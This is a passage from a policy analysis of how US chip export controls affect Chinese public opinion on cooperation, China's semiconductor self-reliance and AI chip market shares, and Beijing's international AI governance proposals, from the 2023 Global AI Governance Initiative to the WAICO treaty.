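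## Surveys and experiments with the Chinese public

Survey experiments can show how American restrictions change opinion, which scholars' articles cannot do because nobody knows what the same scholars would have written without the restrictions. Researchers give some randomly chosen respondents an extra piece of information, ask everyone the same question and compare the answers. Such experiments have found that reminders of American trade restrictions make Chinese respondents less willing to trade and to cooperate on technology. None of the studies below tests whether the chip controls make respondents less willing to cooperate on AI safety.

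### Reminders of American protectionism

Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, ran three experiments during the US-China trade war that began in 2018. Each survey reached about 3,000 people through a Chinese website that pays users for small online tasks. Respondents said whether China should raise or lower trade barriers such as tariffs, on a scale from 0 (raise them a lot) to 10 (lower them a lot). A control group saw only the question. Another group first read that the United States had raised trade barriers on many foreign imports that year.

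| Survey | Setting | Control group's average | Change after the reminder | Share wanting higher barriers, without and with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | A truce in the trade war | 6.6 | about −0.7 | 13% and 26% |
| July–August 2019 | Soon after new US tariffs and Huawei's Entity List entry | about 4.3 | −0.7 | 53% and 68% |
| April–May 2021 | Biden's first months in office | 4.5 | −0.9 | 52% and 70% |

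Reminding respondents about the tariffs had a similar effect under two presidents and in very different periods of the trade war. Many respondents already knew about the tariffs, so this effect may understate how much the policy itself changed opinion. The control group's average fell by about two points between the first two surveys, a period in which Trump raised tariffs sharply and Washington added Huawei to the Entity List. Differences in respondents' age, income and education do not explain that drop. But the tariff increase and the listing came within two weeks of each other, so the surveys cannot separate their effects.

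The second survey also tested whether singling out China affected responses. One group read that American tariffs had hit all major trading partners, and another read that they had hit China hardest while other countries won exemptions. The groups averaged 3.64 and 3.50 respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Respondents who read about the tariffs and were also told that raising China's own tariffs would violate WTO rules reacted more mildly, scoring 0.4 points higher than those who read only about the tariffs.

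The first two surveys included a parallel experiment on high-technology policy, a subject closer to the chip controls. Respondents who read about American restrictions on high-technology products were "much less likely to favor technology cooperation with foreign firms". Both experiments date from 2019, more than three years before the October 2022 rule, and concern business with foreign companies. Government talks on preventing AI accidents would offer different benefits and carry different risks.

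### Retaliation and a wider turn away from exchange

Steinberg and Tan propose two explanations for the effect. Under direct reciprocity, people want to punish the country that wronged them, so they favour barriers against American goods. Under generalized reciprocity, mistreatment by one country makes people less cooperative with every country.

To separate the two, the third survey also asked about trade with the United States specifically. The reminder lowered support for that trade by only 0.17 points. Each point of support for trade with the United States was associated with 0.45 points of support for trade in general, so the wish to retaliate accounts for about 0.08 points (0.17 × 0.45), or 9%, of the total drop of 0.90 points. Steinberg and Tan interpret much of the rest as a sign of generalized reciprocity.

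The 9% estimate is probably too low. Respondents answered the general question first, and Steinberg and Tan estimate that a different question order could raise the share, though to less than 40%. Support for trade with the United States was also only 2.6 in the control group, which left little room for it to fall. Even so, retaliation seems to explain less than half of the effect.

The experiments do not show whether the general turn away from trade comes from resentment, a belief that nobody follows the rules any more, or a new awareness that dependence on foreigners is risky. The last is the reasoning behind self-reliance. Xi expressed it in 2018, when he said that rising protectionism was "forcing us to adopt a self-reliant approach". Resentment could spread to talks on AI safety more easily than concern about dependence could. Steinberg and Tan leave open whether protectionism reduces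 support for cooperation on other issues, such as climate change or global health.

### What respondents would do about the chip controls

China Pulse, a survey by the Carter Center (an American non-governmental organisation) and Emory University, asked directly about the chip controls. *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports the answers of 2,506 adults questioned between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026. A Chinese survey company recruited them from its panel to match the population by age, gender and region. Asked how China should respond to continued restrictions on chip exports, 40% preferred restricting rare earth exports, 35% investing more in China's semiconductor industry, 21% getting round the restrictions through third countries, and 4% negotiating with the United States.

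Zeller and colleagues conclude that more of the public would rather harm the United States than advance China, which they think probably reflects frustration. But the four shares add up to 100%, so respondents seem to have picked one answer each, and the 35% and 21% who chose ways of getting chips together outnumber those who chose rare earths. Fieldwork also began around the time of the Busan truce, when Beijing had just used rare earths to win concessions, so respondents may have seen them as the most practical way to get the controls lifted. And some may have taken China's existing heavy investment in chips for granted and chosen something additional.

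The respondents were not hostile to agreements in general, though the 4% for negotiation looks like a bad sign for any bargain over chips. In the same survey, 57% expected China and the United States to reach a balanced trade deal with low tariffs, while 62% wanted China to retaliate in a new trade war even if that hurt its own economy. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*, which reports other answers from the survey, finds that 73% considered the United States a threat to China's national security. Yet 71% saw common interests with it in global security and 68% in technological innovation.

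The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American research organisation, found a similar mixture earlier in 2025. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports telephone interviews with 1,002 adults between 25 April and 16 June, with a margin of error of about four points. Only 17% called the United States a friend of China. On policy, 61% wanted both friendly cooperation and limits on American power, each when appropriate, while 23% wanted mainly friendly cooperation and 15% mainly limits.

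On 12 May, during the fieldwork, the two governments announced a deal to cut tariffs. Support for mainly friendly cooperation was 18% before the announcement and 28% after it. People who answered the phone in April may have differed from those who answered in June, but the change suggests that tariff relief can improve attitudes within weeks. It is weak evidence of how the public would respond to looser chip controls, because the deal concerned tariffs.

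The interviews also provide evidence on whether American strength makes China more cooperative. Among people who thought the United States had the stronger economy, 32% favoured mainly friendly cooperation, compared with 23% overall. Among those who thought China's was stronger, 25% favoured mainly limiting American power, compared with 15% overall. Advocates of pressure on Beijing would predict this pattern, but education may explain part of it, because graduates were more likely both to rate the American economy as stronger and to see the United States as a friend.

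### Foreign criticism and the belief in containment

American criticism seems to affect Chinese public opinion less than American trade barriers do. For *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, Gueorguiev surveyed roughly 3,000 Chinese internet users in April 2021 and 2,500 that autumn. He told each respondent one of three things, chosen at random: that Western governments criticise China's human rights record, that they criticise its economic policies, or that they criticise China but also praise its development. Respondents then wrote down how this made them feel. The statements slightly changed why people thought the West criticised China, but Gueorguiev concludes that criticism is unlikely to change their views of US-China relations. In another part of the April survey, phrases from Xi's speeches and official guidance had no measurable effect, which suggests that official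 rhetoric does not easily shift these opinions either.

All three statements mentioned criticism, so the experiment compares kinds of criticism and cannot show the effect of criticism compared with none. It also concerns only verbal criticism, which did respondents no material harm. Steinberg and Tan, by contrast, reminded people of a policy that hurt Chinese exporters and then asked about trade itself. Someone could dismiss a speech about human rights and still want higher tariffs after reading about American ones.

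About a quarter of Gueorguiev's respondents thought Western criticism came from a desire to contain China, and nearly 60% thought it came from fear of China's rise. They could choose only one motive, and a government that feared China's rise might well try to contain it, so the first figure probably understates belief in containment. Respondents to the *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security*, a survey by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, believed that the United States was trying to contain China's development, but they still supported economic cooperation with it.

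If the mistrust account is right, people who believe in containment should be less open to cooperation. Gueorguiev found that they were, but only by about 0.05 points on a four-answer scale from "total nonsense" to "definitely worth listening to". More than 80% of all respondents thought arguments for future cooperation, on subjects such as climate change and denuclearisation, were at least possibly worth hearing. However, the comparison may understate the difference. It compares people who chose containment with people who chose fear of China's rise, who were hardly trusting either, and it adjusts for pessimism about the relationship, which a belief in containment could itself cause.

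Gueorguiev also suggests that broad sanctions will provoke more backlash than "surgical" ones, but his surveys did not test this, and they ended a year before the October 2022 rule. The "small yard" policy rested on much the same assumption.

### Opinion on AI safety cooperation

Only one of these studies includes a direct question about AI safety and cooperation with the United States. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024, weeks before the first official AI talks in Geneva. They asked how strongly the students agreed that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". About 61% disagreed, 26% agreed and 14% were neutral or unsure.

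The chip controls had been in place for 18 months when these students were surveyed, and most still thought cooperation necessary. But the survey did not mention the controls, and there is no earlier survey to compare it with. Students who thought cooperation necessary also may not want it on terms that Washington would accept. Their answers did not come from alarm about frontier risk. Only 17% agreed that AI could threaten the human race, and the students ranked it last among the possible causes of human extinction listed in the survey. More students opposed a six-month worldwide pause in developing large AI systems than supported one, by 43% to 35%.

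A larger study suggests less enthusiasm for international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China. Respondents saw pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at people's safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, while those in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation. Chinese respondents' preference for safety over innovation was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

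The chip controls may not explain the Chinese preference for national rules. Americans, who faced no such controls, showed no clear preference for international rules either, and Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that both publics' views reflect their countries' leading positions in AI. The proposals dealt with AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. None mentioned the United States or the kinds of accident that the two governments have discussed.

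### Self-censorship, samples and influence

Chinese respondents may give answers they think are safe. The Star's *What do ordinary Chinese think of US rivalry* (2025) reported that the researchers behind the Chicago Council survey thought self-censorship and fear of monitoring had probably influenced some of their findings. One of them, Yawei Liu, said naming Russia and North Korea as China's closest friends "counters common sense in China". Corvino and Li promised students anonymity but collected their WeChat IDs to pay them.

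The direction of this bias depends on the question. Beijing officially favours international cooperation on AI, so a cautious student would agree that it is necessary. On chip sanctions, the cautious answer is probably to support retaliation. The bias affects experiments less, because respondents in every group have the same reasons for caution, so comparing the groups largely cancels it out. Some bias can remain, because a reminder of American tariffs may also hint at which answer is patriotic.

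Online samples lean towards the young and educated. In Gueorguiev's first survey, 64% of respondents were 30 or younger and fewer than 1% were over 60. Steinberg and Tan had a similar problem, but they ran 21 checks for whether age, income or education changed the effect of their reminders. The only significant difference was that older people reacted more strongly in their first survey. A representative sample might therefore show much the same effect.

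It is harder to connect public opinion to decisions in Beijing. Steinberg and Tan point out that the Commerce Ministry asked for the public's views on Trump's tariff threats in 2018, and that China's leaders then cited public opinion to justify retaliating, but leaders can cite opinion without being bound by it. Beijing suspended its widest rare earth controls under the Busan truce while China Pulse was still collecting answers that favoured restricting rare earths.

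Public opinion probably has even less influence on AI talks, which are technical and mostly private. It would matter more if Beijing had to defend a visible concession, such as allowing American inspectors into a Chinese laboratory. Officials would have little to fear from sending a delegation to discuss testing methods, because the public mostly sees common interests with the United States in security and technology.

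### An experiment that would test the engagement claim

The missing experiment would combine Steinberg and Tan's reminder with a question about AI safety. Half the respondents, chosen at random, would first read a short factual statement about the chip controls. All respondents would then rate a proposal for China and the United States to share the results of tests for loss of human control over AI. Half would read that the United States had proposed it, and the other half that the United Nations had.

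If the controls cause mistrust of Washington, the statement should lower support for the American proposal more than for the UN one. If they cause a general turn away from cooperation, it should lower support for both about equally. If support for neither proposal changes, the controls probably have little effect on the public's willingness to cooperate. If answers varied about as much as in Steinberg and Tan's third survey, a sample about the size of China Pulse, with roughly 600 people in each of the four groups, would be enough to detect a half-point difference between the two effects on an 11-point scale.

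Further versions of the experiment could test the other explanations. To test linkage, some respondents would see a proposal in which Washington also eased its chip controls, to find out whether this restores any support lost because of the reminder. Others would read either that the American lead in AI was growing or that Chinese chip output was growing, and then rate limits on both countries' models. The statement about the controls should have two versions, one citing the military aim and the other the aim of keeping a lead over China, because American officials have cited both.

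To reduce self-censorship, researchers could ask respondents only how many statements on a list they agree with. One group would see three harmless statements, and another would see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "China should refuse AI safety talks until the chip controls end". Nobody reveals an opinion on any single statement, and the difference between the groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive one. This method needs more respondents than a direct question would for the same precision. The experiment would also be worth repeating with students or professionals in AI and foreign policy, who are more likely than the general public to advise on such talks one day.

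## Whether the controls hardened the drive for self-reliance

Beijing set out to replace foreign chips long before the US chip controls of October 2022, and most of the policies it uses today also predate them. Chinese companies were less committed. For decades they preferred foreign chips and chipmaking machines, and their purchases have shifted sharply towards domestic ones only recently. The controls probably affected companies more than they affected the state, though Beijing now also limits companies' purchases of American chips.

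### Chip policy before October 2022

In 2000 Hu Qili, China's minister of information industry, said that China could not build a chip industry "behind closed doors". He cited South Korean chipmakers, which had grown rich by working with American and Japanese companies, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. By 2006 official policy had changed, and a long-term science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and launched "mega projects" to achieve it. Gregory Allen writes in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that these early efforts had less money than later ones.

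In 2014, Beijing set up a $21 billion national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund. It added $35 billion in 2019, and local governments created 15 funds worth another $25 billion, according to CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*. These funds alone totaled $81 billion before the October 2022 rule.

Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, aimed to have Chinese factories supply 40% of the country's chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Defiant Chip Strategy* (2024). A technical roadmap also set targets for chipmaking machines, including making 30% of the equipment for 20–14 nanometre production Chinese by 2025 and producing a Chinese extreme ultraviolet machine by 2030. Officials wrote these targets more than two years before Washington banned sales to ZTE.

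The ZTE ban of April 2018 turned self-reliance in chips from an economic goal into a security one. ZTE could not build its products without American chips and nearly went bankrupt within months. That July, Science and Technology Daily published a series on 35 chokepoint technologies, seven of them in semiconductors. In 2020 the State Council, in its Document No. 8, exempted most chip companies from most import duties and profit taxes, and told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the industry. The five-year plan for 2021–2025 made technological self-sufficiency a "strategic pillar".

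A senior US official told CSIS that on a scale of one to ten, China's drive for self-reliance was "already an eleven" before October 2022. This claim helps the US government defend the controls, because it implies that they could not have made Beijing try harder. But the spending and the tax exemptions support much of the claim.

Some companies had also started to act. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to work full-time on removing American technology from its production. No significant American controls applied to YMTC then, and BIS did not put it on the Entity List until December 2022. Allen concludes that the company acted out of fear of future controls.

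### State policy after October 2022

Beijing's first response to the October 2022 rule was restrained. Officials reportedly considered more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) in new subsidies but had paused the plan by January 2023. In May 2024 the government set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion). ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough*, written soon after the Mate 60 launch, had already mentioned a new $40 billion fund. The three funds were set up five years apart, so Beijing would probably have created the third even without the controls, though it might have been smaller. Oxman (2026), in written testimony to Congress, cited a December 2025 Bloomberg report that Beijing was preparing up to $70 billion in further incentives.

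Estimates of total support vary too widely to show whether spending sped up after 2022. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, gives a figure of $150 billion over a decade. It also quotes the chip historian Chris Miller, who thinks China has invested the equivalent of the American CHIPS Act (about $53 billion) nearly every year since 2014, which would total more than $500 billion.

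The language on technological self-reliance barely changed between China's 14th and 15th Five-Year Plans. The Korea Times reported that self-reliance is a central pillar of the 15th plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. It was also a pillar of the 14th.

Beijing's orders to buyers changed more. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. But an order telling state companies to replace foreign software by 2027 reportedly dates from September 2022, a few weeks before the chip rule. That order was behind "Delete America", an initiative that Harwit (2025), in *PRC Industrial Policy in the U.S.-China Semiconductor Chip Competition*, partly credits for China's reduced reliance on American technology.

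### Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips

In January 2026, a new US rule loosened the controls by allowing sales of the H200 to China. That month, *China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2026), from the Taipei research firm TrendForce, forecast strong demand from Chinese cloud companies and server makers. But Beijing encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary".

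In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s if they applied and said how many they wanted and why. The total for all companies might be less than 200,000 (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Each had an American licence for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

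Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that, by November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them. It gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* noted that the announcement came a day after the American rule on remote access.

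Bessent attributed the "paucity" of H200 orders to China developing its own chips, Mint reported. The chips in Hong Kong suggest that companies lacked permission more than interest, and Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that their need for computing power was growing. The figure of 600,000 warrants some caution, though. If all those chips were part of the $2.4 billion in sales, they would have cost $4,000 each, far less than an H200 sells for, so most of them cannot have been part of those sales.

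Some Chinese companies are switching to domestic chips. TrendForce wrote in its April 2026 *Server Market Bulletin* that limits on the H200 might push ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent towards domestic chips and chips of their own design. By August, it described ByteDance, China's largest server buyer, as shifting to local chips. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own Zhenwu 810E chips, which are said to roughly match Nvidia's H20. These moves do not show whether the companies were more worried about Washington's restrictions or Beijing's.

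### How analysts estimate market shares

The most quoted figure comes from TrendForce, which forecast in June 2026 that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). It expected Chinese chip suppliers' share to rise from 46% to 56%, and the share of chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to rise from 20% to 23%.

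Neither government publishes a count of the AI chips that Chinese companies install, so research firms typically estimate how many chips each supplier shipped, using company accounts and contacts at chip factories and server makers. They then sort the shipments by type of chip and calculate each supplier's share of the total. TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis* (2026) breaks the market down this way. Any figure for the current year is a forecast that includes a guess about what both governments will allow.

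The estimates therefore differ a good deal, even for years that have ended.

| Estimate | What it measures | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, May 2025 | Foreign share of AI servers | 63% | 42% (forecast) | – |
| TrendForce, June 2026 | Foreign share of AI servers | – | 34% | 21% |
| TrendForce, August 2026 | Foreign share of high-end AI chips | – | 55% | about 10% |
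| IDC | Nvidia and AMD's share of AI cards shipped | – | 59% | – |
| Bernstein | Nvidia's share of AI chips | 66% | 40% | 8% |

The May 2025 figures appear in SMM's *China's AI Server Market to See Rise in Local Chip Share* (2025). Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) reports the count by IDC, an American research firm. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reports the estimates by Bernstein, an investment research firm.

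TrendForce's two 2026 forecasts cover different markets, so the drop from 21% to about 10% is not simply a revision. But TrendForce did raise its forecast of Chinese suppliers' 2026 share of the high-end chip market. In December 2025 it expected about half. Eight months later, *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) put the share at nearly 90%, citing "supply chain checks" and doubts that the H200 would get into China.

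Chinese suppliers' share can also rise while the market shrinks. They shipped about 1.6 million of the 4 million cards IDC counted in 2025. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese chips to grow by just over 83% in 2026, which would bring 1.6 million to about 3 million. If those made up 90% of the market, the total would be about 3.3 million cards, fewer than in 2025. This calculation is rough because the two firms define the market differently, but Tom's Hardware also doubts that Chinese factories can fill the gap, partly because Chinese companies do not yet mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

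The estimates also leave out much of China's use of American chips. Nvidia attributes only 2.2% of its revenue to Chinese customers. An analyst at DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, estimates that China accounts for 15–25% of Nvidia's data-centre business once smuggled chips, Chinese-built data centres abroad and remote rental are included, according to *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

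Nvidia's forecast fall from 34% to 21% covers a year in which Washington loosened its rules on the H200 and Beijing restricted purchases of it. TrendForce's *2Q26 Server Market Report* (2026) attributes the decline to "policies", which could mean either government's. Beijing's restrictions were the immediate cause in 2026, but Beijing might never have imposed them if Washington had not shown that it could cut off supply.

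### Whether the trend changed after 2022

Chipmaking equipment offers a better test than AI chips because estimates of its domestic share go back further and are not distorted by remote rental. The domestic share of all chips would be a worse test because estimates of it differ widely. CSIS puts it at about 30% for 2025, while Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025) puts it at about half, up from 13.5% in 2013.

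CSIS reports that Chinese toolmakers supplied 10–15% of China's equipment market before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. For 2023, Allen calculates 9.6% and cites Bernstein's estimate of 15%. To judge whether the later figures break the old trend, we can extend that trend in two ways, assuming the share was 15% in 2021, the top of the range. The steepest possible straight line starts from zero in 2014, the year of the first chip fund, and rises by about 2.1 points a year. A compound-growth curve that starts from an assumed 3% in 2014 rises by about 26% a year, so it gains more points each year.

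| Year | Straight line | Compound growth | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15% | 15% | 10–15% |
| 2023 | 19% | 24% | 9.6% or 15% |
| 2024 | 21% | 30% | 25% |
| 2025 | 24% | 38% | 35% |

Chinese toolmakers were behind the straight-line projection in 2023 and 11 points ahead of it in 2025. That looks like a break in the trend, though it came a year or more after the controls. But the toolmakers were never ahead of the compound-growth projection. Compounding is plausible in a young industry, because a toolmaker whose first machine works well in a factory can sell the next one more easily. Caixin Global reports that sales in China's equipment and materials sectors had grown by more than 20% a year since the late 2000s, although sales can grow that fast without any gain in share. With so few data points, from sources that may use different measures, nobody can tell which projection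 is closer to what would have happened without the controls.

Even a clear break would not isolate the effect of the controls, because Chinese chipmakers were also stockpiling foreign machines. In a hypothetical example, they normally buy $20 billion of Chinese equipment and $80 billion of foreign equipment a year, so the domestic share is 20%. If they expect tighter controls and buy $40 billion of the foreign equipment two years early, the domestic share falls to 14% in the first year (20 out of 140) and rises to 33% two years later (20 out of 60), even though Chinese toolmakers sell no more than before. Executives at the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM said in July 2024 that Chinese customers had bought more than they could quickly install and would probably buy less soon. Chinese toolmakers' sales did grow in these years, so stockpiling cannot explain the whole rise.

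Some of the gains of 2024 and 2025 probably come from earlier measures, including the 2019 chip fund, Document No. 8 and projects like YMTC's, because a factory can take years to test and adopt a new machine. But those measures were partly responses to American action against ZTE and Huawei, so the trend before October 2022 already includes some effect of American restrictions. A comparison that starts at that date would leave that effect out.

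A better comparison would be between machines that the controls cover and similar ones that China can still buy abroad. The evidence is thin, but CSIS reports that Chinese companies made especially large gains in etching and thin-film deposition, where they now supply 40% of the domestic market. It thinks these machines probably went mostly to factories making older types of chip. Chinese chipmakers could still legally import much of the equipment for those factories, so if the controls caused the switch to Chinese machines, they did so mainly by making buyers worry about further US bans.

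Production figures do not show that the controls simply boosted Chinese output either. China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022, and CSIS links the fall to the controls, although the October rule covered less than three months of that year. Output was 17% lower in the first two months of 2023 than a year earlier, and chip imports were 27% lower, according to China-US Focus. Most imported chips were not advanced enough to need a licence, so weak demand for electronics probably explains much of both falls.

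### Faster localisation or higher costs

Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue in the CSIS analysis that the controls "clearly accelerated" self-reliance. Beijing had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with poor results, because foreign ones were better. The controls gave companies their own reason to switch. Those sales help suppliers improve in a way subsidies cannot, because a toolmaker learns what is wrong with its machine when a factory runs it every day.

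Paul Triolo's CSIS paper *China's Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls* supports part of this argument. He reports that Chinese chip companies would all prefer to remain part of the global industry but doubt that the controls will stay narrow. They are therefore prioritizing production lines that need nothing from the West, even for technologies Washington has not yet restricted.

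Allen reads the record differently in *The True Impact*. He accepts that American restrictions since 2018 made China's government and companies more eager for domestic equipment, but the 2022 controls also took away American parts and engineers that Chinese toolmakers had relied on. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese equipment companies grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. He writes that one plausible explanation is that China's willingness to invest was already close to its maximum by 2022, so the new controls mainly made foreign help harder to get. He warns that stockpiling could also explain the slowdown, and the figures leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which do not report their spending.

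Allen also points to industries where Washington imposed no controls. China came to dominate solar cells, and Tesla's Shanghai factory helped build up Chinese suppliers that now serve Tesla's competitors. He thinks the complexity of a technology predicts China's progress better than controls do. That would help explain a finding in Institut Montaigne's *China Trends 24*, which reports that semiconductors were the only one of Made in China 2025's ten priority sectors to miss the government's targets.

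Allen thinks no change in American policy would persuade China to give up on replacing American equipment. He compares the machines to nuclear submarines, which Beijing would buy and copy if Washington offered them, while continuing to build its own. The H200 case supports his view of the government, since Beijing rationed the chip once Washington allowed it. But the comparison fits private companies poorly. ByteDance does not want to make every part of its own supply chain, and would probably have bought far more Nvidia chips if both governments had let it.

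Without the controls, Beijing would very likely still have subsidised domestic chips and set targets for them, as it had since 2014. But Chinese companies would have had less reason to fear losing their foreign suppliers, so Beijing would have had more trouble getting them to buy domestic chips. The controls therefore probably sped up the switch to domestic chips and chipmaking machines, even though they also made it harder for Chinese companies to build good ones. The size of each effect is uncertain.

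American economists lean towards expecting the controls to speed China's progress. In 2025 the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel whether the controls would "substantially raise China's presence in the industry over the next ten years". Weighted by confidence, 5% strongly agreed, 58% agreed, 33% were uncertain and 4% disagreed, according to the center's *Chip War*. Asked whether the controls would substantially help maintain American dominance, 57% were uncertain.

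Comments by Clark Center panellists show how hard it is to separate the controls' effect from what China would have done anyway. David Autor of MIT thought China would "pay a steep cost in the short run" but gain a large strategic asset later. Anil Kashyap of Chicago expected China's presence to grow regardless, which made a causal link hard to draw. Steven Kaplan, also of Chicago, wrote that China "will invest one way or another". Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale had once doubted that the controls worked, but her research convinced her that earlier ones had slowed China. She wrote that if China does come to dominate the industry, it will be "DESPITE the export controls, not because of them".

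## China's global AI governance proposals and summit record

Since October 2022 China has sponsored four international texts on AI: a statement of principles in 2023, a United Nations resolution in 2024, an action plan in 2025 and, in 2026, the treaty that sets up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Beijing objected to technology denial most openly in the 2023 principles and more mildly in the later texts. All four cover frontier risk only briefly, although China's own technical guidance now covers it in some detail. China has also signed most of the statements from the international AI summits.

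### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tightened its chip controls the day before. International Business Times highlighted the Initiative's call for "equal rights" in AI development and its objection to groups that "obstruct" other countries.

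The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) is about 900 words long. Two sentences, totaling 35 words, concern technology denial. They state China's opposition to "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and to disrupting the AI supply chain "through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" is the usual UN term for sanctions that a state imposes on its own authority, so it covers the US chip controls without naming them.

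About 90 words of the text concern misuse, testing and control, more than twice as many as concern denial. China asks countries to stop terrorists and criminal gangs from misusing AI, proposes tests that vary with the level of risk, and wants developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Only the eight-word clause on human control is clearly about the most extreme risks. The proposed tests could equally be meant for less extreme ones, such as bias in a hiring program.

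Officials must have drafted the Initiative before the 17 October rule came out, though the 2022 rule could have influenced it. Beijing had also already paired warnings about AI risk with complaints about technology restrictions. In July 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. MIRI's collection quotes these remarks but omits a passage from the same speech in which Zhang accused some developed countries of using exclusive clubs to obstruct other countries' technology.

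China's mission sent the Initiative to the UN Secretary-General five days after the announcement, in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*. The Initiative supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on a new international institution to govern AI.

### The UN resolution and the action plan

The General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus on 1 July 2024, with American support. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that China had co-sponsored an American-led resolution on AI that March. The Chinese resolution is mainly about helping developing countries train people and build infrastructure. It responds to technology denial by calling for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Washington could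 accept that wording because it names no restriction, and because American officials would deny that security-based licence rules are discriminatory. On risk, the resolution repeats the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" from the American text and adds little about loss of control. It also leaves out military uses.

A year later, China published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The White House had released its own AI plan a few days earlier, according to the American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025).

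The Chinese plan contains no objection to monopolies, exclusive groups or coercive measures. The closest it comes is an aim to "reduce and remove technology barriers". A separate safety section of about 150 words covers risk assessment, testing, data protection and sharing information about threats. The plan also omits the 2023 clause on keeping AI under human control, apart from a general mention of "controllability". Most of the other twelve sections concern development, including data, computing power, energy, open-source software and help for poorer countries.

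The milder wording may reflect better relations, since Washington had just allowed sales of the H20 again. China may also have wanted a plan that other governments could adopt without taking sides. But Beijing had not dropped the complaint. In his speech presenting the plan, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. That November, China's contribution (2025) to a UN commission on science and technology reproduced the 2023 Initiative, not the newer plan.

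### WAICO

China proposed a new international organisation at the same conference. Global Times (2025) presented it as a response to calls from the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Foreign Ministry official, said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

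On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify the agreement and that WAICO had 38 founding members. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force.

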